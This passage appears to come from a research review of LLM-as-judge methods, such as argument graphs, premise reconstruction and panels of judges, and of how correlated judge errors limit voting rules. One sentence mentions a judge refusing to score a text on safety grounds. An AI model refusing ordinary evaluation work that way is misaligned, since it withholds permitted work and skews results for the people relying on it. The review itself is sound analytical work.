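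The six models were small or old, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B. On the Metaculus questions, news summaries raised Gemma-2's accuracy from 68% to 81% and Mistral-7B's from 61% to 79%, but GPT-4o-mini did not improve on its 81%. On Good Judgment Open, the effect was inconsistent. *New York Times* summaries raised Llama-3's accuracy from 63% to 75% in one configuration and lowered it from 75% to 44% in another.

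The six models' average accuracy fell with the deeper graphs, from 73% to 66% on Good Judgment Open and from 72% to 70% on Metaculus, when they had no news and the claim started at 0.5. These graphs are attractive because an objection in the second layer can undercut a supporting argument, as in the brake-pad example, but that did not improve accuracy here. Gorur and colleagues saw a similar drop when they merged graphs from different models, and suspect that the second layer contained irrelevant arguments.

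Merging combines similar arguments from two or three graphs and usually averages their base scores. Some merged graphs beat both of their sources, but others did worse than the better one. Llama-3 alone reached 81% on Metaculus, but merging its graph with Gemma-2's gave 68%, the same as Gemma-2 alone.

The published tables compare ways of building argument graphs but don't include the same model answering the question without a graph. They therefore show that news can improve an argument graph, but not that the graph improves on an unconstrained judge. Forecasting accuracy is also a loose test of rigour, because a well-reasoned forecast can turn out wrong.

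### More agreement between judges

The strongest quantitative evidence for argument graphs is about reproducibility. *GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, May 2026) compares two ways of ranking the arguments in a debate. In holistic ranking, a judge reads all the arguments and puts them in order. With GRASP, the judge only scores how strongly each argument attacks each of the others, from 0 to 1, and a fixed formula turns those scores into a ranking.

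Write $A_j$ for the combined attack on argument $j$. The program finds it by multiplying each attack score by the attacker's current strength and adding up the results. Write $B_j$ for the combined defence, which comes from arguments that attack $j$'s attackers. Here the program multiplies each defender's strength by the two attack scores that link it to $j$. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much attack and defence count. Each argument starts with a strength $s_j$ of 1, and the program repeatedly applies

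$$s_j \leftarrow \frac{1 + \beta B_j}{1 + \alpha A_j}$$

until the strengths stop changing. Attackers increase the denominator and defenders the numerator. In practice each round moves a score only part of the way to its new value, which steadies the process. Misra and colleagues prove that the scores settle on a single solution if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are small enough. They used larger values in their experiments, and the scores still settled on every artificial graph in their tests.

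Take a claim that faces one strong objection (1.0), a rebuttal that strongly attacks the objection (1.0), and a fourth argument that weakly attacks the rebuttal (0.3). With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the final strengths are:

- fourth argument: 1.00, since nothing attacks it
- rebuttal: $1 / (1 + 0.3) = 0.77$
- objection: $(1 + 0.5 \times 0.3) / (1 + 0.77) = 0.65$
- claim: $(1 + 0.5 \times 0.77) / (1 + 0.65) = 0.84$

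The claim outranks the objection because the rebuttal defends it. Without the rebuttal, the claim would score 0.50 and the objection 1.00.

Five models wrote 7,000 arguments on 50 debate topics, either independently or in ten-turn debates. Six other models, including GPT-5.2 Chat, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, then judged the arguments. The table shows how well the judges' rankings matched one another, measured by Kendall's tau.

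| Method | Independent arguments | Ten-turn debates |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic ranking | 0.337 | 0.309 |
| Holistic ranking, with a definition of what to rank by | 0.393 | 0.064 |
| GRASP | 0.623 | 0.626 |

Two judges ranked about 81% of pairs in the same order with GRASP, and about two-thirds with holistic ranking. Explaining the criterion in the prompt did not produce this gain, and it eliminated most of the agreement in the ten-turn debates.

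Some of the gain may come from averaging rather than from the graph. A holistic judge produces its ranking in one response. For a debate with 20 arguments, GRASP uses 380 separate scores from each judge, so random errors in single scores tend to cancel out. Misra and colleagues did not run a control in which judges made the same number of comparisons but picked the better argument each time, so it is unclear how much of the agreement depends on tracing attacks and defences. The number of scores also grows roughly with the square of the number of arguments, so a report with 500 claims would need 249,500 from each judge.

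### What GRASP leaves out

GRASP measures what Misra and colleagues call structural sufficiency, or how well an argument withstands the attacks actually made in the debate. They say it does not measure persuasion, factuality or rhetorical appeal. In the strict version, an argument passes if something in the debate attacks each of its attackers. An argument with no attackers passes automatically.

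This default can reward arguments that nobody answered. In a debate on giving young people's votes extra weight, one argument claimed without evidence that blockchain voting platforms could keep such a system secure and that pilot programs already handled complex voting rules. Its average incoming attack was only 0.17, and GRASP ranked it between first and third of 40 for all six judges. The same judges had placed it between 17th and 39th when ranking holistically. Misra and colleagues present the case as a success for consistency, but the lower holistic rankings may have been right.

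More generally, GRASP's ranking correlated at about −0.96 with the total attack on each argument, so it was close to a list of the arguments from least to most attacked. Defence still mattered on small artificial graphs where the definition determines which argument should win. GRASP broke 0.3% of those requirements, compared with 7.1% when the researchers switched defence off and 22.8% for an older method that only adds up attacks.

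To test whether the scores track persuasion, Misra and colleagues used 5,717 online debates in which people had voted for the more convincing side. GRASP picked the winner 49.3% of the time, and its margin had essentially no correlation with the margin of votes (−0.009). They take this as evidence that structural strength and convincingness are different things. The evidence is weak because a small entailment model built the graphs for this test instead of the LLM judges, and bad graphs would also give results near chance. Even if the score is unrelated to persuasion, it may not measure soundness.

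The study did not vary the fluency of the arguments, so it cannot show whether fluent writing affects GRASP's judgments. Every generating model was prompted to write in a plain, analytical style without rhetorical flourish. The judge still reads both texts when it scores an attack, so it might score a well-written objection higher than a clumsy one with the same content.

### Whether the graph matches the text

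Misra and colleagues checked their attack scores against human-written arguments from the debate site iDebate, where each point has a counterpoint written to answer it. Across 152 pairs, judges gave the true counterpoint an average attack score of 0.756, compared with 0.382 for other arguments on the same page. The judges scored a randomly chosen true counterpoint higher than a randomly chosen other argument about 83% of the time.

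That figure is less impressive than it looks, because about half of the arguments on a page are on the same side as the point, and a judge that could only tell the two sides apart would reach about 75%. On a harder test, the judges gave the true counterpoint the highest attack score of all for 23% of points. Guessing among the roughly 13 opposing arguments per page would succeed about 8% of the time. The judges clearly had some ability to recognise which argument answered which, but they usually ranked another argument above the true counterpoint.

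The six judges' attack scores also correlated with one another, mostly at 0.55 to 0.95. Part of that agreement may again come from the judges recognising who is on which side. But when the researchers kept only the attacks scored above 0.6 in one debate, the judges' graphs looked different.

Debates are easier to map than ordinary prose because participants state their positions and reply to each other. Dycke and Gurevych found that GPT-4o-mini extracted the logic of research papers with 77% accuracy. Gorur and colleagues used news summaries directly as arguments and had a model label each one as supporting or attacking a forecast. Accuracy on Good Judgment Open was 29% to 49%, far below that of models that wrote their own arguments. Gorur and colleagues suspect that the summaries lacked a proper argumentative structure.

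### Turning a bad inference into a false premise

Argument reconstruction goes further than labelling arrows by writing out every premise that a conclusion needs, including those the author left unstated. For the brake pads, the stated premise is that the new pads last longer, and the conclusion is that they make buses safer. The missing premise is that any pad that lasts longer makes buses safer. Adding it makes the argument valid and puts the error in an explicit premise, where a claim checker could find it.

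Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewScore*, built a system that does this for criticisms in peer reviews. They call a criticism misinformed if it is wrong about the paper or depends on an incorrect premise. The reconstruction runs in a loop:

1. A model reads the criticism and the paper, then lists the premises and the conclusion.
2. A model translates the list into formal logic.
3. A solver, a program that checks logical consistency, tests whether the premises guarantee the conclusion. If they don't, the model tries again.
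4. A model translates the logic back into English and judges whether it still represents the reviewer's argument. If it doesn't, the model tries again with that feedback.

The loop stops after ten rounds. Models mostly failed to produce reconstructions that were both valid and faithful without it. When Claude Sonnet 3.7 used the loop, every reconstruction was valid, and people rated their faithfulness at 4.5 out of 5 on average. The criticisms being reconstructed were short, so the rating is weak evidence of how well the method would handle an argument that runs through a whole paper.

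Fifteen graduate students labelled 657 review points about 40 papers. Of these, 422 were criticisms with supporting reasons, which the system had broken into 1,748 premises. The table gives F1 scores for two ways of finding the misinformed ones among these 422 criticisms. In one, the model and the students each rated the criticism as a whole. In the other, they rated each premise, and a criticism counted as misinformed if any premise was false.

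| Model | Whole criticism | Premise by premise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.218 | 0.481 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.137 | 0.466 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.157 | 0.462 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.146 | 0.298 |

This is the best evidence that judging the parts of an argument can be sounder than judging it all at once, because the standard is expert judgement about real mistakes. But the two columns use different answer keys. A criticism with one false premise among five may pass when judged as a whole but count as misinformed under the second, stricter key, so that key probably contains more misinformed criticisms. That alone can raise F1. For example, a judge that flagged every criticism would score 0.18 if 10% were misinformed and 0.33 if 20% were.

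Weighted kappa on the original five-point ratings also rose for all four models, from 0.182 to 0.353 for GPT-5, so the improvement is unlikely to come only from counting more criticisms as misinformed. Part of the improvement may have come from the students' labels becoming clearer. Ryu and colleagues had found that people disagreed about whole criticisms because they weighted the true and false premises differently.

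Even the best of these scores reflects many errors. The models' remaining disagreements with the students on these criticisms came mostly from misreading, faulty reasoning, or siding with a minority of the students. Showing Claude Sonnet 4 the authors' reply to the review raised its F1 from 0.403 to 0.493, so part of the difficulty was missing information.

Reconstruction can also hide a flaw, because a model may repair the argument it is supposed to test by supplying a more careful premise than the author had in mind. The faithfulness check should prevent this, but another language model performs that check. Gemini 3 Pro was similarly generous when it marked exam answers in a study by Mao and colleagues.

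### How well models judge a single argument

Every method here relies at some point on a model's judgement of a short piece of reasoning. In May 2026, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, tested that judgement with 12 open-weight models. The models compared pairs of arguments on the same topic, 13,952 pairs in all, and chose the better one or declared a tie. They did this separately for three qualities:

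- logical quality, which is whether the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient for the conclusion
- rhetorical quality, which covers credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, tone and arrangement
- dialectical quality, which is how far the argument helps to settle the disagreement, including by answering objections

The best judge, Llama-70B with three worked examples, reached an average kappa of 0.493 against human choices. In this study, a judge that always picks the first argument scored 0.41 to 0.44, and random answers scored 0.28 to 0.29. An ordinary kappa would give zero to a judge that always picks the first argument, so 0.493 does not mean the moderate agreement it normally would.

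Llama-70B matched the human choice on 53% of pairs, compared with 46% to 48% for always picking the first argument and 36% for random answers. Taking 36% as chance agreement gives an ordinary kappa of roughly 0.27. Llama-70B picked up real differences in quality, since the ranking built from its choices correlated with the human ranking at 0.47, compared with 0.10 for always picking the first argument. The human choices are noisy because only one crowdworker judged each pair.

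Llama-70B agreed with human choices about equally often on logic (kappa 0.493), rhetoric (0.493) and dialectic (0.494), so by this measure it judged logic no worse than rhetoric. It may still not have distinguished the two, because a judge with one general impression could produce the same pattern if the human choices overlapped enough. Asking models to consider each component, such as whether the premises were sufficient, did not consistently help.

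Consistency was a poor guide to quality in this study. Several small models gave identical answers in all three runs, including Olmo2-7B, whose rankings had almost no correlation with the human ones.

*Can LLMs Really Judge?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, July 2026) reduces a debate between several models to the single best-supported rationale for each candidate answer. In a full debate, the transcript grows and the outcome tends to follow the majority, which hides how well a model can judge reasons. On knowledge questions, models remained susceptible to plausible misinformation even with most of the surrounding text removed, as one would expect if they had no source to check it against. On reasoning tasks, they showed some ability to tell good answers from bad, but it was fragile under pressure.

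### Scoring essays and summaries by their structure

A graph can also help judge a single text. Rocha, Cozman and Villata define a minimum standard for essays in *Assessing the Minimal Dialectical Quality in Argumentation*. An essay meets it if its arguments support its main points and it effectively rebuts any counterarguments it raises. The standard deliberately ignores rhetoric and factual correctness and uses only what is in the text, so it covers only internal errors.

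Their August 2026 system, MiDiQE, has three modules. One extracts the argument graph, another rates the individual arguments, and a third uses probabilistic logic to calculate the probability that the essay meets the standard. The essay passes if that probability exceeds a set threshold. The design is neuro-symbolic, meaning it combines trained models with explicit logical rules.

Rocha and colleagues found that the results aligned well with human assessments of essay quality. This agreement supports the view that structure reflects something readers value. It is less useful as evidence that the method separates rigour from fluency, since people's overall assessments may also reward good writing. The standard also counts only counterarguments that the essay raises, so an author could avoid having to rebut an objection by never mentioning it.

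*ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2026) uses argument structure to find what a summary leaves out. It starts with sentences from a court opinion that annotators have labelled as issues, reasons or conclusions. GPT-4o splits each sentence into small facts and checks which ones appear in the summary. The score for each label is the share of its facts that the summary covers, and the overall score is the average across labels.

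In their example, a summary reported a court's ruling on a search warrant in full but included only one of the three facts in the issue and one of the three in the reason. Its score is $(0.33 + 0.33 + 1)/3 = 0.56$. A reader can see from the three terms that the summary kept the verdict but lost most of the reasoning behind it. The roles do pick out what matters, since they cover only about 8% of the text of court opinions in the collection they used but two-thirds of the text of the reference summaries.

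On 87 summaries of legal opinions, ARC's scores correlated with the ratings of two legal experts at 0.465 (Kendall's tau). FActScore, adapted to check the same content without grouping it by role, reached 0.405, and a simple measure of shared words reached 0.391. With so few summaries, the differences could be due to chance. People had also labelled the roles, so ARC's scores were based on a correct map.

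### Agreement is not error detection

A method can make judges agree more without making them catch more errors. If six judges all miss the same false step, their graphs and rankings will match. GRASP's gain in agreement, from about 0.32 to 0.62, is therefore evidence only of consistency. The forecasting results measure whether predictions came true, and the essay results measure agreement with people.

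There is little evidence that mapping an argument helps a judge catch planted errors. The experiments on GRASP, the forecasting graphs and ReviewScore used no planted errors. ReviewScore comes closest because it looks for real mistakes that people had identified, but those mistakes are in short criticisms of papers, not in the papers.

Dycke and Gurevych's damaged papers would allow a direct test of mapping. A system could map the original, the version with broken logic and the version with harmless edits, then compute the strength of the main finding in each. If mapping works, the strength should fall for the broken version and stay the same for the harmless one. Comparing these results with those of an unconstrained judge using the same model would show how much the map adds.

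The outcome would probably depend on the type of damage. If an edit weakens a result but leaves the conclusion unchanged, the two conflict within the paper, and a model that compares them directly has a good chance of detecting the conflict. But an edit that turns a correlation into a cause may leave nothing in the paper that contradicts the new claim. The mapped support would then look as strong as before unless the model recognised that a correlation is not enough to show causation.

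## Combining the verdicts of several judges

Rubrics, sources and argument maps change how a single judge works. A panel combines several judges' verdicts on the same text into one, in the hope that some judges will catch what others miss.

In 2024, Verga and colleagues proposed replacing a single large judge with a panel of smaller models from different developers. According to *LLM-FACETS* (2026), the panel outperformed one frontier judge on several datasets and cost up to seven times less. The proposal was tested on short answers to factual questions, as Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, and judging those is a different task from finding the flaw in a well-written argument.

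### Rules for combining verdicts

Suppose three judges give a text 8, 7 and 3 out of 10, and any score below 5 counts as an objection. The panel's verdict depends on the rule for combining their scores.

| Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Average | 6 |
| Median | 7 |
| Majority vote | Pass, two to one |
| Two judges, and a third only if they disagree | Pass |
| Lowest score | 3 |
| Flag if any judge objects | Flag |
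| Discussion | Depends on who persuades whom |

If the judge who gave a 3 has found a fatal flaw, only the lowest-score and any-objection rules act on it, but the same rules let one mistake decide the outcome if that judge has misread the text.

A judge can also fail completely, for instance by refusing to score a text on safety grounds or by giving every text the same mark. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) shows that one such judge can bias a simple average without limit, and proposes a more robust way of averaging. A fixed scale limits the bias, but it can still be large. If two judges give an 8 and a broken one gives a 0, the average is 5.3 and the median is 8. However, the median would also ignore a 0 from the only judge that had detected an error.

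### What averaging removes

Write judge $i$'s score as

$$s_i = q + b + e_i,$$

where $q$ is the score the text deserves, $b$ is a bias that all the judges share, and $e_i$ is the judge's own error, with variance $\sigma^2$. Let $r$ be the correlation between any two judges' errors. The sum of $M$ errors has variance $M\sigma^2 + M(M-1)r\sigma^2$, and dividing by $M^2$ gives the variance of the average:

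$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{\sigma^2}{M}\big(1 + (M-1)r\big).$$

Independent judges would give $\sigma^2/M$, so the panel is worth

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1 + (M-1)r}$$

independent judges. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 9/5 = 1.8. Adding more hardly helps, because the value can never exceed $1/r$, which is 2 in this case.

The shared bias $b$ does not appear in the variance. If every judge adds half a point for polish, the average of a thousand judges still includes that half point.

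Averaging judges' scores can even make a shared bias more likely to decide the ranking. Suppose two texts are equally sound, but every judge gives the more polished one an undeserved extra half point, and the random errors in each judge's scores have a standard deviation of one point. A single judge ranks the polished text higher 64% of the time, because random error often outweighs the bias. Nine judges with independent errors rank it higher 86% of the time, because averaging reduces the random error but leaves the bias unchanged.

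### When each judge misses most errors

Majority voting rests on a result that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters are independent and each is right more often than not, a larger majority vote is more accurate. Three judges who are each right with probability $p$ reach

$$P(\text{majority right}) = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p),$$

which is 64.8% for $p = 0.6$.

The result reverses when $p$ is below one half, and many judges catch planted errors well under half the time. If each of three judges catches 40% of errors, the majority catches only 35.2%. A rule that flags the text when any judge objects catches $1 - 0.6^3 = 78.4\%$. The table adds the assumption that each judge wrongly flags 10% of sound texts.

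| Rule | Faulty texts flagged | Sound texts flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 40.0% | 10.0% | 0.65 |
| Majority of three | 35.2% | 2.8% | 0.66 |
| Any objection | 78.4% | 27.1% | 0.76 |

In a batch of 100 texts, 20 of them faulty, the any-objection rule would flag about 16 of the faulty texts and 22 of the sound ones. The rule may suit screening texts before human review, but not rejecting them automatically.

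These figures assume that judges miss errors independently. Suppose instead that half of all errors are ones that no judge can detect, and that each judge independently catches 80% of the rest. Each judge still catches 40% overall, but the any-objection rule now catches just under 50%, because no voting rule can catch an error that every judge misses.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested such rules on the Singapore feedback about buggy Python programs, with the same 14 models as judges. Most of the models caught less than 25% of the feedback that experts had labelled invalid. A majority vote caught 19.2%. A "minority veto", which rejects a piece of feedback if at least four judges object, caught 30.9% and passed 95.5% of the valid feedback.

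If each judge had independently caught 25% of the invalid items, the majority vote would have caught about 4% and the four-vote veto about 48%. The actual results were much closer together, as happens when judges catch and miss the same errors. Only roughly 36% of the items the veto flagged were actually invalid, because invalid items made up only about 7.5% of the feedback. Jain and colleagues also needed labelled data to find that four votes was the best threshold.

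With labelled data, a developer can also correct the panel's bias directly, at least for some purposes. If a judge accepts a share $v^+$ of valid items and rejects a share $v^-$ of invalid ones, and a model's true share of valid output is $g$, the judge will accept

$$P = g\,v^+ + (1-g)(1-v^-).$$

If a judge accepts 97% of valid outputs ($v^+ = 0.97$) and rejects 20% of invalid ones ($v^- = 0.20$), and it accepts 95% of a model's outputs, then about 88% of those outputs are actually valid. Jain and colleagues fitted this equation to all 14 judges at once, using human labels for five models. Their largest error in estimating a model's share of valid outputs was 1.2%, compared with 2.8% for the best veto. The correction estimates how often a model is wrong, but it can't identify which outputs are wrong.

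### Tie-breakers

*DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) saves money by using a third judge only when the first two disagree. In its main tests, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B marked short answers as right or wrong, and GPT-3.5-turbo settled the disagreements. All the judges saw reference answers.

For yes-or-no verdicts, DAFE gives the same result as a majority vote of all three judges, because the third vote can change the outcome only when the first two disagree. It is therefore no more accurate than a majority vote, but it uses fewer calls. If the first two judges disagree on 20% of the answers, DAFE averages 2.2 calls per answer instead of 3.

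The majority verdict did better than any of the three judges separately. For Llama's answers to HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, its agreement with the human majority was 0.953 (Cohen's kappa), compared with 0.832 to 0.899 for the individual judges. On FreshQA, whose questions concern recent facts, the judges' macro-F1 scores for Mixtral's answers were between 0.70 and 0.78, and the majority's was 0.936. Macro-F1 weights right and wrong answers equally. If we treat these scores roughly as accuracies, a majority of three such judges with independent errors would reach only about 0.82, so these three must rarely have made the same mistake.

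Having the correct answer in the prompt made that easier, because the remaining errors are mostly mistakes in comparing two short strings, and different models make different mistakes. Badshah and Sajjad found that Mistral sometimes disregarded the reference, while GPT-3.5 tended to reject valid answers that used different wording. It is unclear whether models' mistakes would also differ when judging a long argument with no reference. If the first two judges both accept a fluent but invalid argument, DAFE never calls the third judge.

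### Taking the lowest score

In *LEXAM*, Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) grade long answers to law exam questions with GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3, and keep the lowest of the three scores. They chose this rule to limit any bias a model may have towards answers from its own family, since a high score from one judge has no effect if another judge gives a lower one.

They tested the panel on 50 answers that three legal experts had graded from 0 to 10. For each expert, they checked whether the panel or that expert came closer to the average of the other two experts' grades. The panel came closer on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers. This is a good result for a hard task, but an expert who grades unusually strictly or leniently would lose such a comparison even with sound legal judgement. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 also passed the test when judging alone, so the test doesn't show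 how much the lowest-score rule contributed. The judges also had a professor's model answer and a prompt that two lawyers had refined.

Taking the lowest of several judges' scores lowers the result whether or not a text is faulty. If three judges' errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the lowest score is on average 0.85 points below the typical one, or 0.6 points below if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. This offsets leniency, and Fan and colleagues found GPT-4o to be the most generous of four models they compared. But subtracting a fixed amount from every score would also offset leniency. Taking the lowest score helps to detect errors only if at least one judge marks faulty answers down more than sound ones.

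### Discussion between judges

In a discussion, judges read each other's reasons and may change their verdicts. One judge could point out an error that the others then recognise, which cannot happen under any voting rule. The judges could also persuade each other to drop a correct objection.

*SLMJury* (2026) compared single judges, panels, and discussions between judges, using small models on a task with right-or-wrong verdicts. The best single judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time, and the best of ten three-judge panels 89.61%. The best discussion reached 87.04%, slightly below the 87.81% the same model achieved without discussion. When different models debated, the best result was more than three percentage points below the strongest participant's accuracy. These results cover only one discussion format, and the paper notes that debate has helped on open-ended tasks.

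### How often judges make the same mistake

Everything so far depends on how correlated the judges' errors are. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this on four tests for nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In three of the tests, the models judge small inferences, such as whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the answer key is the majority view of 100 people per item. In the fourth, RewardBench, they choose the better of two answers.

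On the first test, MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the formula gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective judges. The table compares the panel's accuracy with that of its best member and with the panel's accuracy in a simulation where the judges erred independently.

| Test | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Nine independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
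| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Comparing a panel with its best single judge is a demanding test, because identifying that judge requires labelled data. The gap between the panel and what independent judges would achieve matters more. Weighting the judges by their accuracy, or estimating their reliability statistically, closed at most 11% of that gap.

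Unanimous verdicts were also wrong far more often than they would have been if the judges had erred independently. On MNLI, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges.

Choosing models from different companies reduced the correlation between their errors only slightly. The average correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different developers, and the most similar pair was Claude and Gemini (0.60). Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average correlation to 0.456. Some of the shared errors may reflect ambiguous items, though Kohli found that human disagreement about an item explained only a small part of the gap on MNLI. The items are far shorter than a research report, so the exact numbers may not apply to reports.

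Other studies have found similar results. *RoPoLL* reports that correlations between judges typically range from 0.3 to 0.7. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. According to Kohli's account of that study, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on some benchmarks. On a four-option multiple-choice test, random wrong answers would match a third of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch also compared LLM judges with "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of judge, and found that the LLMs repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

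Taking several votes from the same model adds even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the small model Qwen3-1.7B scored 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five on LLMBar, the test with superficially appealing wrong answers.

For a panel that decides what to accept, the dangerous case is a false claim that every judge accepts. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, compare how often this happens with how often it would happen by chance:

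$$\text{lift} = \frac{\text{share of false claims that all judges accept}}{p_1\,p_2\,p_3},$$

where $p_j$ is the share of false claims that judge $j$ accepts. They altered true claims to make them false and showed them to three small models without any reference. For two kinds of alteration, the lift was 3.1 and 18.1, although the correlations between the judges' misses were similar (0.40 and 0.37). The lift can be so large because the product shrinks quickly. If each judge accepts 15% of false claims, independent judges would all accept only 0.3% of them, so even a modest number of shared misses is many times the expected figure.

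A procedure that asks for a second look only when judges disagree would never catch these claims.

### When the whole panel likes the wrong text

The errors that judges share could be anything. Several studies suggest that a liking for text that merely looks good is among them.

In the Touché 2025 competition, systems debated a simulated opponent. Annotators decided whether each reply met four standards drawn from the philosopher Paul Grice. Quality, the standard closest to rigour, requires a reply to be correct and supported by evidence. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (Miyaguchi and Johnston, 2026) later analysed how six LLM judges from 2024 and 2025 had scored 4,000 replies.

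The judges agreed strongly, especially when they were models from the same family. Claude Opus 4's and Claude Sonnet 4's scores correlated at 0.84, and GPT-4.1's and GPT-4o's at 0.77. Miyaguchi and Johnston also used a statistical model that estimates each judge's accuracy from its agreement with the others, without an answer key. For Quality, these estimates averaged 0.687. But the judges' average F1 against the official labels was 0.244.

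The size of that gap means little because estimated accuracy and F1 are different measures. The organisers' baseline evaluator is a better comparison. It had perfect recall and a precision of 0.24 on Quality, which is what an evaluator would get by approving every reply. This implies that about 24% of replies met the standard. Only 15% to 18% of the replies that each LLM judge approved met it, so by the official labels, an approved reply was less likely to meet the standard than one picked at random.

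The likely reason appears in the systems' results. The annotators passed every reply from the organisers' baseline system on Quality, but only 2% to 31% of the replies from the six systems built on frontier models. Yet the judges' average scores ranked those six systems above the baseline. Averaging the scores of more judges of this kind would only have reinforced that ranking.

In one exchange, a user cited photographs from space as evidence that the Earth is round. The system was supposed to give a counter-argument, but it remarked on the limits of photographs and then offered more evidence for a round Earth. The annotators failed the reply on all four standards, but all six judges passed it on all four.

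Part of the mismatch may come from the definition of "Quality". Miyaguchi and Johnston note that it covers factual accuracy, evidence, reasoning and usefulness without specifying what a judge should check. Their published prompt also has no field for the evidence the system retrieved, so the judges may have lacked information they needed. But in the flat-Earth exchange, the fault was in the text itself.

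*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) gives an example from longer writing. A model wrote an investor pitch for a company offering paid school tutoring in China. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored it 9.3 and 9.9 out of 10 and praised its professional tone and formatting, and GPT-5.1 also scored it above 9. None of them mentioned that China had banned the business model in 2021. When each judge first had to write down what it knew about the subject, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1's to 3.7, while Gemini's stayed at 9.9. At least two of the judges already had the relevant knowledge, and the panel had agreed because they didn't use it.

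Song and colleagues take the general drop in agreement under this procedure as evidence that the original consensus was superficial. For essays and other texts by DeepSeek-R1, the average correlation between judges fell from 0.64 to 0.43. This drop is weaker evidence than the example because each judge also wrote its own rubric in the new procedure, and judges who apply different criteria will disagree more even if the original consensus was sound.

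Baumann and colleagues, whose rewritten papers gained points from every AI reviewer, also measured how far the reviewers agree. AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and at 0.15 with human scores. If an average judge's score correlates with a target at $\rho$, the average of $M$ such judges correlates with it at

$$\rho_M = \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{M}{1+(M-1)r}},$$

where $r$ is now the correlation between the judges' scores. Even an unlimited number of these reviewers would reach only 0.15/√0.49 = 0.21. Whatever the AI reviewers have in common is mostly not what the human reviewers see. The human scores aren't a perfect measure of rigour either.

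The reviews were similar in wording as well as in score. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, whereas the most common phrases in the conference's human reviews each appeared in fewer than 1%. Averaged human scores were also better predictors of acceptance. Among 8,015 papers with both kinds of review, they ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one 82% of the time, compared with 71% for AI scores. Some of that advantage comes from the fact that the people who made the decisions had read the human scores.

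The reliability of a consensus among judges also depends on what they are rating. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared how well five judges agreed with people to how well people agreed with each other. The judges reached 88% of the human level of agreement when rating task quality, but only 58% and 66% on two more subjective criteria.

### Where panels have helped

A panel helps most with mistakes that only one judge makes. Li and colleagues tested this on news summaries that three developers of summarisation systems had rated from 1 to 5 on four qualities, with 3 or less counted as poor. Each panel averaged its members' scores. The judges were older models and could see the source article. The summaries were short, although the study is about judging long-form text.

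The table shows each panel's F1 score for finding the poor summaries. The strong panel consists of GPT-4, Llama-3-70B and Claude Sonnet, and the weak panel consists of GPT-3.5, Prometheus 2 and Mixtral.

| Quality | Best strong judge | Strong panel | Best weak judge | Weak panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Factual consistency | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Fluency | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
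| Relevance | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

The strong panel beat its best member on every quality, but by no more than 0.03, and Li and colleagues had chosen its members based on their results on the same summaries. The weak panel gained almost nothing and did worse on coherence. This fits the voting arithmetic, in which combining judges that miss most errors does not produce a panel that finds them.

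The benefit was larger for someone who didn't know which judge to pick. Across all possible choices of judges, the median F1 for factual consistency (averaged over good and poor summaries) rose from 0.653 for one judge to 0.715 for three, and the spread between choices fell by more than 40%. Larger panels narrowed the spread further, but the best three-judge panel still scored highest overall.

Averaging worked because the models had different biases, which partly cancelled out. Llama tended to mark long summaries as irrelevant, GPT-4 penalised short ones, and Claude marked summaries down for faults outside the criterion. Averaging would not have removed a bias that all three shared.

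Differences in strictness can cancel out in the same way. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5% of the statements it checked, GPT-5.4 Thinking 53.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41.7%. With a majority vote, the result doesn't depend on which of these judges a developer chooses. A vote can also reduce favouritism towards a judge's own model family, if no family dominates the panel. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found this favouritism in judges from all four families it tested, so the make-up of a panel can change which model wins.

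Making the judges' errors less similar would help more than adding judges. Kohli calculates that lowering the correlation from 0.39 to 0.20 would make nine judges worth 3.5 independent votes instead of 2.2. Weaker models are one source of variety. In the Touché data, judges built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated with the frontier judges at only 0.17 to 0.27. But a judge that guesses at random is also uncorrelated with the others, so variety helps only if the judges can tell sound texts from faulty ones.

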